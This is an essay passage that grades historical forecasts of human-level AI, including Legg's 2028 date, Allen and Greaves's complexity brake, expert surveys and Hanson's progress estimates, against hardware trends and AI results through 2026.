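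These maps are still a long way from a map of the human brain. Biologists published the first complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system, that of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. The fly's came 38 years later and had about 460 times as many neurons, which is a doubling every 4.3 years. At that pace, a map of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would arrive around 2107. The trend is very rough because it rests on two points, and better machines could speed it up. Still, on the brain alone, "the end of the century" doesn't look like a foolish guess. Even a complete map doesn't supply a theory, since biologists have had the worm's for forty years and still can't fully explain its behavior.

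Meanwhile AI advanced without a theory of the mind. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 drew partly on neuroscience, since its sliding filters go back to studies of the cat's visual cortex around 1960. But that knowledge was old and fairly general, and the transformer draws on neuroscience even less. The help now goes mostly from AI to neuroscience. Tracing the fly's neurons by hand would have taken too long, so neural networks did most of the tracing and people corrected the mistakes.

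Language models also answer the tightrope question easily. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* guessed in 2011 that human-level AI would probably not be far off once a program could do that. Allen and Greaves deserve some credit for recommending the order that worked. Developers first trained models on text about almost everything, then gave them extra training for particular tasks. But Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that this would require a theory of cognition.

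### Whether the Nobel-quality theories arrived

Someone could defend Allen and Greaves by citing the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. They asked for Nobel-quality theories, and the physicist John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, of the Toronto team that won the ImageNet contest, shared that prize for work on neural networks. Perhaps the breakthroughs that Allen and Greaves called for came early.

The dates spoil this defence. Hopfield published his network in 1982. It stores patterns in the connections between units that are either on (+1) or off (−1), and each state of the network has an energy:

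E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the states of two units, *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of their connection, and the sum covers every pair. The connections are set so that each stored pattern has a low energy. If a user enters a damaged picture, the network switches one unit at a time whenever doing so lowers the energy, and usually ends up at the stored picture most like the damaged one. In 1985 Hinton and two colleagues added randomness and a rule for learning the connections from examples, which let a network produce new patterns resembling the examples.

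Both ideas were more than 25 years old when Allen and Greaves asked for new ones, and neither is a theory of human cognition. Today's language models don't use either idea directly. They are trained by adjusting each parameter to reduce the error, a method that Hinton and others made popular in 1986.

The transformer of 2017 is a better candidate, since it really was new. But it is an engineering design, and nobody has a full theory of why it works as well as it does. Researchers still can't trace in detail how a large model arrives at most of its answers. If anything, this supports the complexity brake, because understanding has fallen behind while ability has grown. The brake slowed the people trying to explain minds much more than the people trying to build useful ones. (Whether it would slow an AI that was improving itself is a separate matter.)

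### The mathematics of 2026

Tightrope questions don't test Deutsch's claim, because their answers are implicit in what people have already written. New mathematics is more relevant. Mathematicians had worked for generations on some of the problems that were solved in 2026, and no solution existed for a model to copy.

One concerns the equations for the flow of a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

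The velocity is *u*, the pressure is *p*, the fluid's viscosity is *ν*, and *f* is any outside force. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it doesn't. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives the fluid to infinite speed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

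On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a stronger result, in which the same thing happens with *f* = 0. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026), Terence Tao describes the result as heavily AI-assisted. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies this. The dispute matters for Deutsch's claim, which is about where new ideas come from.

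On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. This would limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for counting them is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

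Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still need to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one Riemann made (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the code within a day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), and two organisations that look after Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the result.

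### Is a proof an explanation?

In September 2025, at an event in Berlin, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch to imagine a future model that reconciled quantum theory with gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would change his mind. He also admitted that he had once thought only an AGI could hold an open-ended conversation. ChatGPT could do so, and he still didn't consider it an AGI.

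Deutsch added in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that an AGI must be free to form its own conjectures and aims, so a program that only pursues a goal someone else set can't be an AGI.

By these standards the Riemann proof falls short in two ways. First, Claude didn't choose the problem. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge had been interested in it since his student days, and that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Second, mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but the proof hasn't yet explained why to anyone. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of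 slop". Deutsch made explanation the test in 2012, so his defenders can't be accused of inventing it to avoid defeat.

But the case is weaker than it looks. MoveTheNeedle.news also reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A suggestion that survives every attempt to find a mistake in it is very close to what Popper meant by conjecture and criticism. Human mathematicians usually work on problems that others have posed, so if that disqualifies Claude, it disqualifies many of them too. Some of their proofs are also too long for any one person to follow.

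Deutsch can still argue that criticism is easy in mathematics. Lean rejects a bad step immediately, so a program can try enormous numbers of ideas. A scientist with a new theory of gravity has to work out what would count against it, and perhaps invent an experiment. The proofs of 2026 don't show whether AI can do that well.

His claim that no AGI exists is therefore "unclear", partly because his definition excludes any program that lacks even one mental ability characteristic of people. AI could do most intellectual work and still not qualify. His claim about method did worse. He thought that people who ignored Popper were working in "an entirely different field" and would get no closer to AGI. They built larger networks, trained them to predict text and then rewarded them for correct answers. The resulting networks aren't AGI in Deutsch's sense, but they are closer to it, having learned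 to converse and to help prove theorems.

### The premise that failed

Allen and Greaves's second premise was false, at least for the abilities AI has gained so far. Developers didn't need a theory of cognition to write the software, because they wrote only a short training program and the network learned the rest. Similarly, engineers built passenger aeroplanes long before anyone could simulate a bird.

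The other premises have held up reasonably well. Software did matter as well as hardware, and neuroscience has not advanced exponentially. The complexity brake is harder to measure, but the history of brain mapping is consistent with it. Most of what Allen and Greaves wrote about the brain was sensible, but it still led them to the wrong conclusions about AI. Their forecast remains open, because the singularity has not happened, 2045 is nineteen years away, and the end of the century is much further off.

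Allen and Greaves also had less excuse than Deutsch for the mistake. They described both routes around brain science in their own article, and rejected the second mainly because AI researchers hadn't made it work yet. The evidence in 2011 justified doubts about that route, but not the claim that only a deep understanding of cognition would make it work.

Kurzweil's own route, reverse-engineering the brain, did no better. In 2002 he called it conservative to expect a detailed model of the human brain within twenty-five years, and with one year left nobody is close. He joined Google in December 2012 to work on language, but other researchers there designed the transformer, and they did it without reverse-engineering the cortex. He was right that a compact design could learn an enormous amount from experience and that computing power would grow steeply. His date for the Turing test may well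 prove correct, but if so, AI will have passed it by a route he treated as secondary.

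## Legg's forecast of human-level AI around 2028

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, began to expect human-level AI in about 2025 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2008 he finished a doctoral thesis on the theory of very intelligent machines, then joined the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience institute at University College London. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014.

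Legg reviewed his forecast on his blog once a year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he tried for the first time to state how unsure he was. He thought 2025 was the most likely year, his average date was 2028, and he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He later added that the forecast followed a log-normal distribution and assumed that nothing like a nuclear war happened first. On 31 December 2011 he kept those dates and also predicted that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years.

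### Faster computers and hints from the brain

Legg began by plotting the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, as measured by LINPACK, a standard test in which a computer solves a large set of equations. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that exponential growth couldn't last another decade, and he pointed out that they had been wrong. He expected the fastest computers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030.

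He also noted that a desktop computer with two good graphics cards could do about 10¹³ operations a second. He had read a paper in which graphics cards trained deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to limit progress toward AGI any longer. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, and he looked to the brain for an answer.

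Neuroscientists seemed to be close to understanding how the brain does reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. The leading account was temporal difference learning, in which a learner keeps a prediction of future reward and corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here *V(s)* is the reward the learner expects from its present situation, *r* is the reward it then gets, and *V(s′)* is the reward it expects from the next situation. The number *γ* makes distant rewards count for less, and *α* sets the size of the correction. If a rat gets juice it didn't expect, the bracketed term is positive, so the rat expects more next time. Dopamine-releasing brain cells appear to signal roughly the bracketed term. Legg asked leading researchers whether they would understand the whole system within ten years, and they told him they already had a good idea of how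 it worked.

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was harder. Legg doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon enough to help. He guessed instead that within ten years machine learning would produce "hierarchical temporal generative models" good enough to do what the cortex does. Such a model would build complicated patterns out of simple ones, follow how they change over time and generate new examples.

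Legg wanted only hints from the brain. He told a reader that each hint reduces the number of designs a researcher has to consider. He therefore didn't share the assumption, which Allen and Greaves made two years later, that AI had to wait for a theory of cognition.

### Working through the distribution

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This suits a forecast of an invention, which can't arrive before the forecaster writes but may take far longer than expected. The distribution has a long tail on the late side, so the mean comes after the mode (the most likely date), and the median falls between them.

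Legg didn't give a starting point. Counting from the beginning of 2010, his mode is 15 years away and his mean is 18. Two numbers, *μ* and *σ*, determine the whole curve:

- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the mean by the mode removes *μ* and leaves e^(3σ²/2) = 18/15 = 1.2, so *σ*² is about 0.122 and *σ* is about 0.35. The median is then 15 × e^0.122, or 16.9 years, which falls in December 2026. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.645σ), or about 1.77, gives 9.5 and 30.1 years. The range from 2019 to 2040 therefore leaves 5% of the probability on each side.

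The table compares this curve with the range in Legg's 2009 post and with a 2011 interview in which he gave the years by which he thought human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

| Chance of arrival by that year | Curve from Legg's mode and mean | Range in the 2009 post | 2011 interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2019 | 2018 | |
| 10% | 2020 | | 2018 |
| 50% | 2026 | | 2028 |
| 90% | 2036 | | 2050 |
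| 95% | 2040 | 2036 | |

The mismatch with the 2009 range probably comes from a difference in definition. Legg may have meant the narrowest range that contains 90% of the probability, which on a lopsided curve differs from the range that leaves 5% on each side. For this curve, the narrowest range runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, close to what he wrote.

The interview answers are a bigger problem. Counted from 2010, they are 8, 18 and 40 years. A log-normal curve fits them almost perfectly because each is about 2.2 times the one before, but its *σ* is about 0.63, nearly twice the earlier figure, and its mean is around the end of 2031. Both forecasts assumed no catastrophe would intervene, so this condition doesn't explain the difference. Legg may have answered from memory and given his mean, 2028, as the year with a 50% chance.

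### Shulman's objection

The wider curve is closer to what Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, thought reasonable. In a comment on the 2009 post, he pointed out that other people with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience gave very different dates. He argued that anyone who was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036 therefore needed a good explanation of why the others were wrong.

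Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed all three of neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted this was probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both fields who strongly disagreed with Legg's dates. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, adding that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help much. When Shulman asked how much cognitive science he had read, Legg said not a lot.

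Shulman had the stronger argument in this exchange. Even if Legg had good reasons to think 2025 the most likely year, they didn't necessarily justify leaving only 10% for everything outside a window of less than two decades. That requires confidence that most of the people who disagree have missed something, and Legg had barely looked at what some of them knew. The outcome won't settle whether he was overconfident, since an overconfident forecast can still turn out to be right.

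### Supercomputers, slightly late

The hardware forecasts are the easiest to grade. In November 2009 the fastest computer on the official list was Jaguar, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 1.76 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. In November 2020 it was Japan's Fugaku, with 4.4 × 10¹⁷, about 250 times as many. Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, became the first on the list to pass 10¹⁸, in May 2022. Legg had forecast an increase of about 570 times, a little over twice the actual figure. Since he wrote "about" and "roughly", the forecast counts as nearly right.

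His figure of 10²⁰ before 2030 looks much too high on the same test. El Capitan, which took first place in November 2024, ran at 1.74 × 10¹⁸, about four times Fugaku's speed four years earlier. At that pace, the record would reach 10²⁰ in about 2036.

But LINPACK requires numbers accurate to about sixteen digits, and developers can train neural networks with much less precise ones. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, each with a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, for a total of about 10²⁰. Computers therefore reached Legg's number early when measured by low-precision operations, which matter more for AI. Increased spending was a large part of the reason. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while computing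 power per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year.

Legg was less accurate about desktops. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) summarises a talk Legg gave in London on 31 October 2009, in which he assumed that desktop computers capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second would be widely available by the early 2020s. One of the best graphics cards of 2022, Nvidia's RTX 4090, did about 8 × 10¹³ at the precision Legg had used for his 2009 figure. It came within a factor of two of his target only with the lowest-precision number formats.

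Legg was also too quick to say that computing power was no longer the obstacle. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, which would have taken Jaguar more than five years at full speed. Legg did write that faster computers would remain important because they let researchers test more ideas and use less efficient algorithms, and this described the next decade better than his conclusion did.

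### The methods that lasted

Legg named four lines of research that might produce a substitute for the cortex, and none became the basis of a general system.

Deep belief networks were the most promising. Researchers trained them one layer at a time, because training a deep network all at once had worked badly. By 2012 faster hardware, more data and better units had made the layer-by-layer stage unnecessary, and the Toronto team that won the ImageNet contest skipped it. Liquid computation uses randomly connected units whose connections stay fixed, and trains only the part that reads their activity. Slow feature analysis looks for properties that change slowly, such as which object is in view, while individual pixels change quickly. Temporal graphical models describe how hidden causes at one moment affect the next. Specialists still use the last three methods.

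Legg's description of what he was looking for has proved more accurate than his list. "Hierarchical temporal generative model" fits a language model well, because a language model has many layers, handles text as a sequence and generates more of it. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019, within Legg's ten years.

It is harder to say whether language models do the job of a cortex, but Legg himself compared the two in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He said that a model's parameters resemble the connections in the cortex, and that the text it is working on resembles working memory. He thought models still lacked anything like the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name today and remember it tomorrow.

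Reinforcement learning lasted too. DeepMind combined it with deep networks to play Atari games from raw pixels in 2013 and to beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Developers now use it to train language models by rewarding correct answers. But AI researchers had worked out temporal difference learning in the 1980s, before anyone linked it to dopamine. Neuroscience gave Legg a reason to take the method seriously when, as he recalled, many people were telling him that it had nothing to do with AGI. In the early 2020s, neuroscientists were still arguing about what dopamine cells signal.

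Legg left a better argument out of the 2009 post. As Patel reminded him, his thesis had suggested testing a program's intelligence by having it fill in missing words in a text, which is close to how developers train language models. The thesis drew on work by Marcus Hutter, who had described an ideal agent that first predicts sequences as well as possible and then searches for the actions that bring the most reward. In this theory, an excellent predictor already has much of what general intelligence requires. Legg said in 2023 that events had closely matched the theory.

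### The proto-AGI that nobody built in 2019

Legg used "proto-AGI" to mean a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned instead of programmed. The system would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. He expected one by the end of 2019.

By then researchers had separate learned programs for each of the four abilities, but no single system with all of them. The first serious candidate was Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022. It was a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 604 tasks. DeepMind turned text, images, button presses and robot arm movements into sequences of numbers, and the network learned to predict what an expert would do next. The same network could caption photographs, chat, play Atari games and stack real blocks. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

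Gato doesn't quite meet the description, because it had no hearing and usually needed extra training before it could do a new task. The large language models of 2022 were much better at new problems, but most handled only text. Developers combined sight, hearing and fluent language in widely used models in 2023 and 2024, and robot control came later. The forecast was wrong by two and a half years if Gato counts, and by about five if a system must have every item on the list.

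Legg's defenders can reasonably argue that he judged the technology well, because somebody could have built Gato in 2019. It was smaller than GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, so the computing power was available. But he forecast that people would see such a system, which also required somebody to think it worth building.

### How near the models of late 2026 are

Legg didn't define "roughly human level" in 2009, and two years later he called the phrase vague. In the 2025 Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. He gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He said "full AGI", which would match even the achievements of an Einstein or a Mozart, would follow three to six years later.

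He also proposed a two-stage test. Examiners would first give the system thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify it. A team allowed to examine the system's inner workings would then spend a month or two looking for anything that people can typically do and it can't. If they found nothing, Legg would accept the system as an AGI for practical purposes.

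In that December 2025 interview, he thought existing models would fail. They were poor at learning new skills over weeks or months, as people do in a new job. They also had trouble reasoning about pictures, such as judging which of two cars is really bigger when one is further away.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the age of AGI had begun. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed. Legg told the Financial Times in September that the declaration was premature and that he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires a system to do most economically valuable mental work. Legg had himself predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny the arrival of human-level AI when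 it came.

Better models followed in November, and their results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark are the best argument that they are close to human level. The benchmark consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

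This is close to a milestone Legg chose in the 2011 interview, when he was asked what achievement would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceives, and carry what it learned from one game to another. ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn games fairly directly, though a high score doesn't show how much a model carries over between them.

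Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was much less impressed when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the results by hand and gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, struggled to tell which findings were important, and preferred their own work to better work by people.

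Epoch employs specialists, so its standard is much higher than Legg's. A typical person would also fail most of these tasks, so the results don't show that the models fall short of minimal AGI. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, and one did far better at the work, which shows how little a benchmark can reveal about performance in a job. A perfect score on short games is therefore weak evidence that a model could learn an ordinary office job over several months, as typical people routinely do.

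The models of late 2026 do not yet pass Legg's strict test for minimal AGI. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that they still miscount objects and misjudge positions in pictures that people find easy, and one such failure is enough to fail the test. But in *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, use a looser definition that requires only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The best models probably meet that definition for short written tasks, though not clearly for long ones. Genewein and colleagues judged the models they knew to be superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". That still seems right, though by a smaller margin.

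### Keeping the same date for seventeen years

Legg's 2028 forecast is still open, and current AI models are close enough to human level that it could well come true. People often praise him for never changing it. Hannah Fry, who hosts the Google DeepMind podcast, called him "incredibly consistent".

Legg's forecasts have been less consistent than they seem. His 2009 curve gave human-level AI a 63% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, not 50%. More importantly, a forecaster should lower that chance as years pass without the event, unless other evidence raises it. If Legg had used only the 2009 curve and the fact that human-level AI hadn't arrived, his estimate would have fallen to 49% by October 2023, when he spoke to Patel, 34% by December 2025 and 28% by September 2026. To stay at 50%, he must have given considerable weight to the progress of those years. That was reasonable, but his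 later forecasts depend as much on recent models as on what he knew in 2009.

### What a nearly right date can show

Legg's 2009 curve gave a probability of about 6% to human-level AI arriving during 2028. Someone who had spread their probability evenly over the rest of the century would have given that year about 1%. If human-level AI did arrive in 2028, the result would favour Legg's forecast over the even one by more than five to one. That would be fairly good evidence that he knew something, but it wouldn't show which of his reasons were right.

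Other people reached the same date by different methods. In *How long before superintelligence?*, Tyler drew a curve that also peaked around 2025, though for machines much cleverer than people. He thought that hardware gave only an earliest possible date, and preferred to extrapolate from tests of ability, above all the game of Go. He expected Go programs to reach the top only when AI was nearly at the human level. DeepMind's program reached the top in 2016, and it could only play Go. Since Tyler reached 2025 by a different method, the date isn't evidence for Legg's neuroscience, even if it was a good guess.

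Legg may also have been lucky in when he wrote. AI researchers have often put human-level AI a couple of decades ahead. In the collection of past forecasts that Grace corrected, 54% of those by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years after the forecaster wrote, compared with 36% of all forecasts. If every generation predicts it in about twenty years, one of them will eventually be right. But Legg had named 2025 a decade earlier and hadn't moved it, which partly answers this objection. A forecaster who always said "twenty years" would have reached 2029 by then.

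The best support for Legg's method is that his most general prediction came true: computing power kept growing, and learning algorithms improved until they could use it. This happened even though the four methods he named led to little, so his argument didn't depend on any one of them. The neuroscience contributed much less to his forecast, and someone could have reached the same date without it.

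In 2023 Legg gave Patel a stronger version of this argument. Computing power and data would both grow exponentially, which would make algorithms that could use them more valuable, so people would look for such algorithms and find them. In the 2020s they would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This describes what happened very well. But the 2009 post doesn't mention the growth of data, and Legg gave this account after language models had succeeded. He may well have believed it in 2001, as he remembers, but a grader can give full credit only for the reasons he published at the time.

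Legg also had some influence on the result. He thinks DeepMind may have sped AI up a little, though he expects others would have made most of the same advances before long. But if DeepMind's successes drew in much of the money and talent that followed, the forecast was accurate partly because Legg's own work helped make it come true.

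## Two questions put to experts: when, and how far along

Between 2009 and 2013, several groups surveyed experts about when human-level AI would arrive, and the typical answer was 2040 or 2050. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson instead asked experienced researchers how much of the distance to human ability their own field had covered in the previous twenty years. Most said 5% to 10%, and at that pace it would take centuries to cover the rest.

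### Surveys that asked for a date

The earliest of these surveys took place in March 2009 at an AGI conference in Washington. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the 21 respondents, 17 of whom were doing AI research. The questions covered milestones including passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grader (about nine years old) and doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize.

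In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute polled people at its own conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as one that can replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

The largest survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), ran from late 2012 to 2013. Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups and asked about a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. They later thought they should have made clear what "most" meant.

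Each survey asked for the years by which the respondent saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The table gives the median answers. The 2009 dates are those for the Turing test, as listed in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. (AI Impacts is a research group that Katja Grace leads.)

| Who answered | Number | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | unknown | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
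| Future of Humanity Institute conference, 2011 | 35 | about 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups combined | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

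Bostrom used the combined dates in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Those dates skew early because attendees of the two AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers, and the other three groups all gave later 50% years. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), people who work on AGI are likely to be optimistic because those who think a project is hopeless rarely join it, and because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. The same page also mislabels the combined dates as those of the most-cited researchers, which makes that group's 50% year look ten years earlier than it was.

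Sceptics may also have been less willing to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and told the organisers that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied. Only three then answered, too few to settle the matter, and the two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than their colleagues did.

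Answers could differ greatly between audiences. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and another fifty chose "never".

### What the respondents got right and wrong

Human-level AI in the sense of these surveys has not arrived, so their main forecasts cannot be graded yet. The 2009 survey is easier to grade because some of its milestones are within reach. The median 10% year was 2020 for all three milestones above. The 50% years, which Sandberg and Bostrom quote for comparison, were 2030 for the third-grade pupil, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality work.

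Language models could do most of a nine-year-old's written schoolwork by about 2023. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, though no program has yet passed the two-hour version in Kurzweil's bet. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 is arguably work of Nobel quality, if mathematics counts and if Claude can share the credit with the mathematician who steered it. On these generous readings, all three events fell between the years the experts gave for a 10% and a 50% chance, so the forecasts were reasonable, though a little too slow.

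One respondent in 2009 also argued that advances in language processing could enable a program to pass a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a child. Something similar happened with the Winograd schema test.

The group was less accurate about funding. Goertzel and colleagues asked what would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year, and respondents moved their dates by only a few years. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several expected large sums to slow the field down, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. The respondents stood to gain from the money, so their doubts were probably sincere. But deep learning models improve with more computing power, which money can buy, so spending has mattered far more than they expected. Still, a government that spent $100 billion in 2009 might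 well have spent it on the wrong methods.

Surveys about dates usually don't record reasons that can be graded, but Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches would contribute most, and let respondents choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Developers later built language models from these last three, each of which most respondents had left out, even though the survey began weeks after a neural network won the ImageNet contest. Many experts evidently partly shared Allen and Greaves's belief that AI would need a better account of the mind.

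### Hanson's question

Hanson researched AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In August 2012 he went back to a conference on reasoning with probabilities and wondered how far the field had come. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing an important event in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he called this "actually pretty impressive, once you understand just how hard the problem is".

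He guessed that in twenty years AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability, at least in the areas he knew, and that progress had not sped up. A few veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked other researchers he met the same question.

Hanson looked for people who had spent at least twenty years in their field. He asked them about the field as they had understood it at the start, because otherwise they might redefine the field to fit whatever had gone well.

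If a field covers a share *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years. A share of 10% gives 200 years and 5% gives 400, including the first twenty. The table applies this formula to some of the answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page the group updated as Hanson collected more answers.

| Field | Who answered | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Human level at a constant rate |
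|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | none | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | none | 2192 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | not given | 2093 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster | after 3990 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slower | 2195 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster | 2196 |
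| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster | 2396 |

One exception was Boi Faltings, who said that constraint satisfaction programs, which solve problems such as fitting lessons into a timetable, had passed people twenty years earlier. But most answers were low, and Hanson concluded that at this pace AI would probably take another hundred years or more, "and maybe a great many centuries".

### How much rests on the constant rate

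Hanson called this an outside view, but the method is only as good as its assumption about pace. Suppose a field has covered 7.5% of the distance. At a constant rate it needs about 247 more years. If the share covered doubles every five years instead, the time left is

5 × log₂(100 / 7.5) ≈ 18.7 years

so a field at 7.5% in 2012 would reach human level in about 2031. The same doubling applied to Cardie's 20% gives 2025 instead of 2093. The five-year figure is invented, but it shows that a modest-looking change of assumption can remove more than two centuries.

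The veterans of 2012 said they hadn't noticed any acceleration. That is evidence against the share doubling every five years, because half of all the progress would then have come in the last five. However, people may not call steady doubling an acceleration. A researcher whose programs make half as many errors every few years could easily describe progress as steady.

The constant rate is also hard to reconcile with the growth of computers. Computing power per dollar had been rising about tenfold every eight years, so it had grown several hundredfold over the period the veterans were looking back on. Another 372 years at that pace (the median that AI Impacts later calculated from Hanson's answers) would multiply it by more than 10⁴⁶, which is probably more than physics allows. Either progress would have to stop depending on hardware, or the experts' percentages couldn't keep rising in a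 straight line. In 2012, someone could reasonably reply that progress was limited by ideas and that hardware hardly mattered, but deep learning has since made that position much harder to defend.

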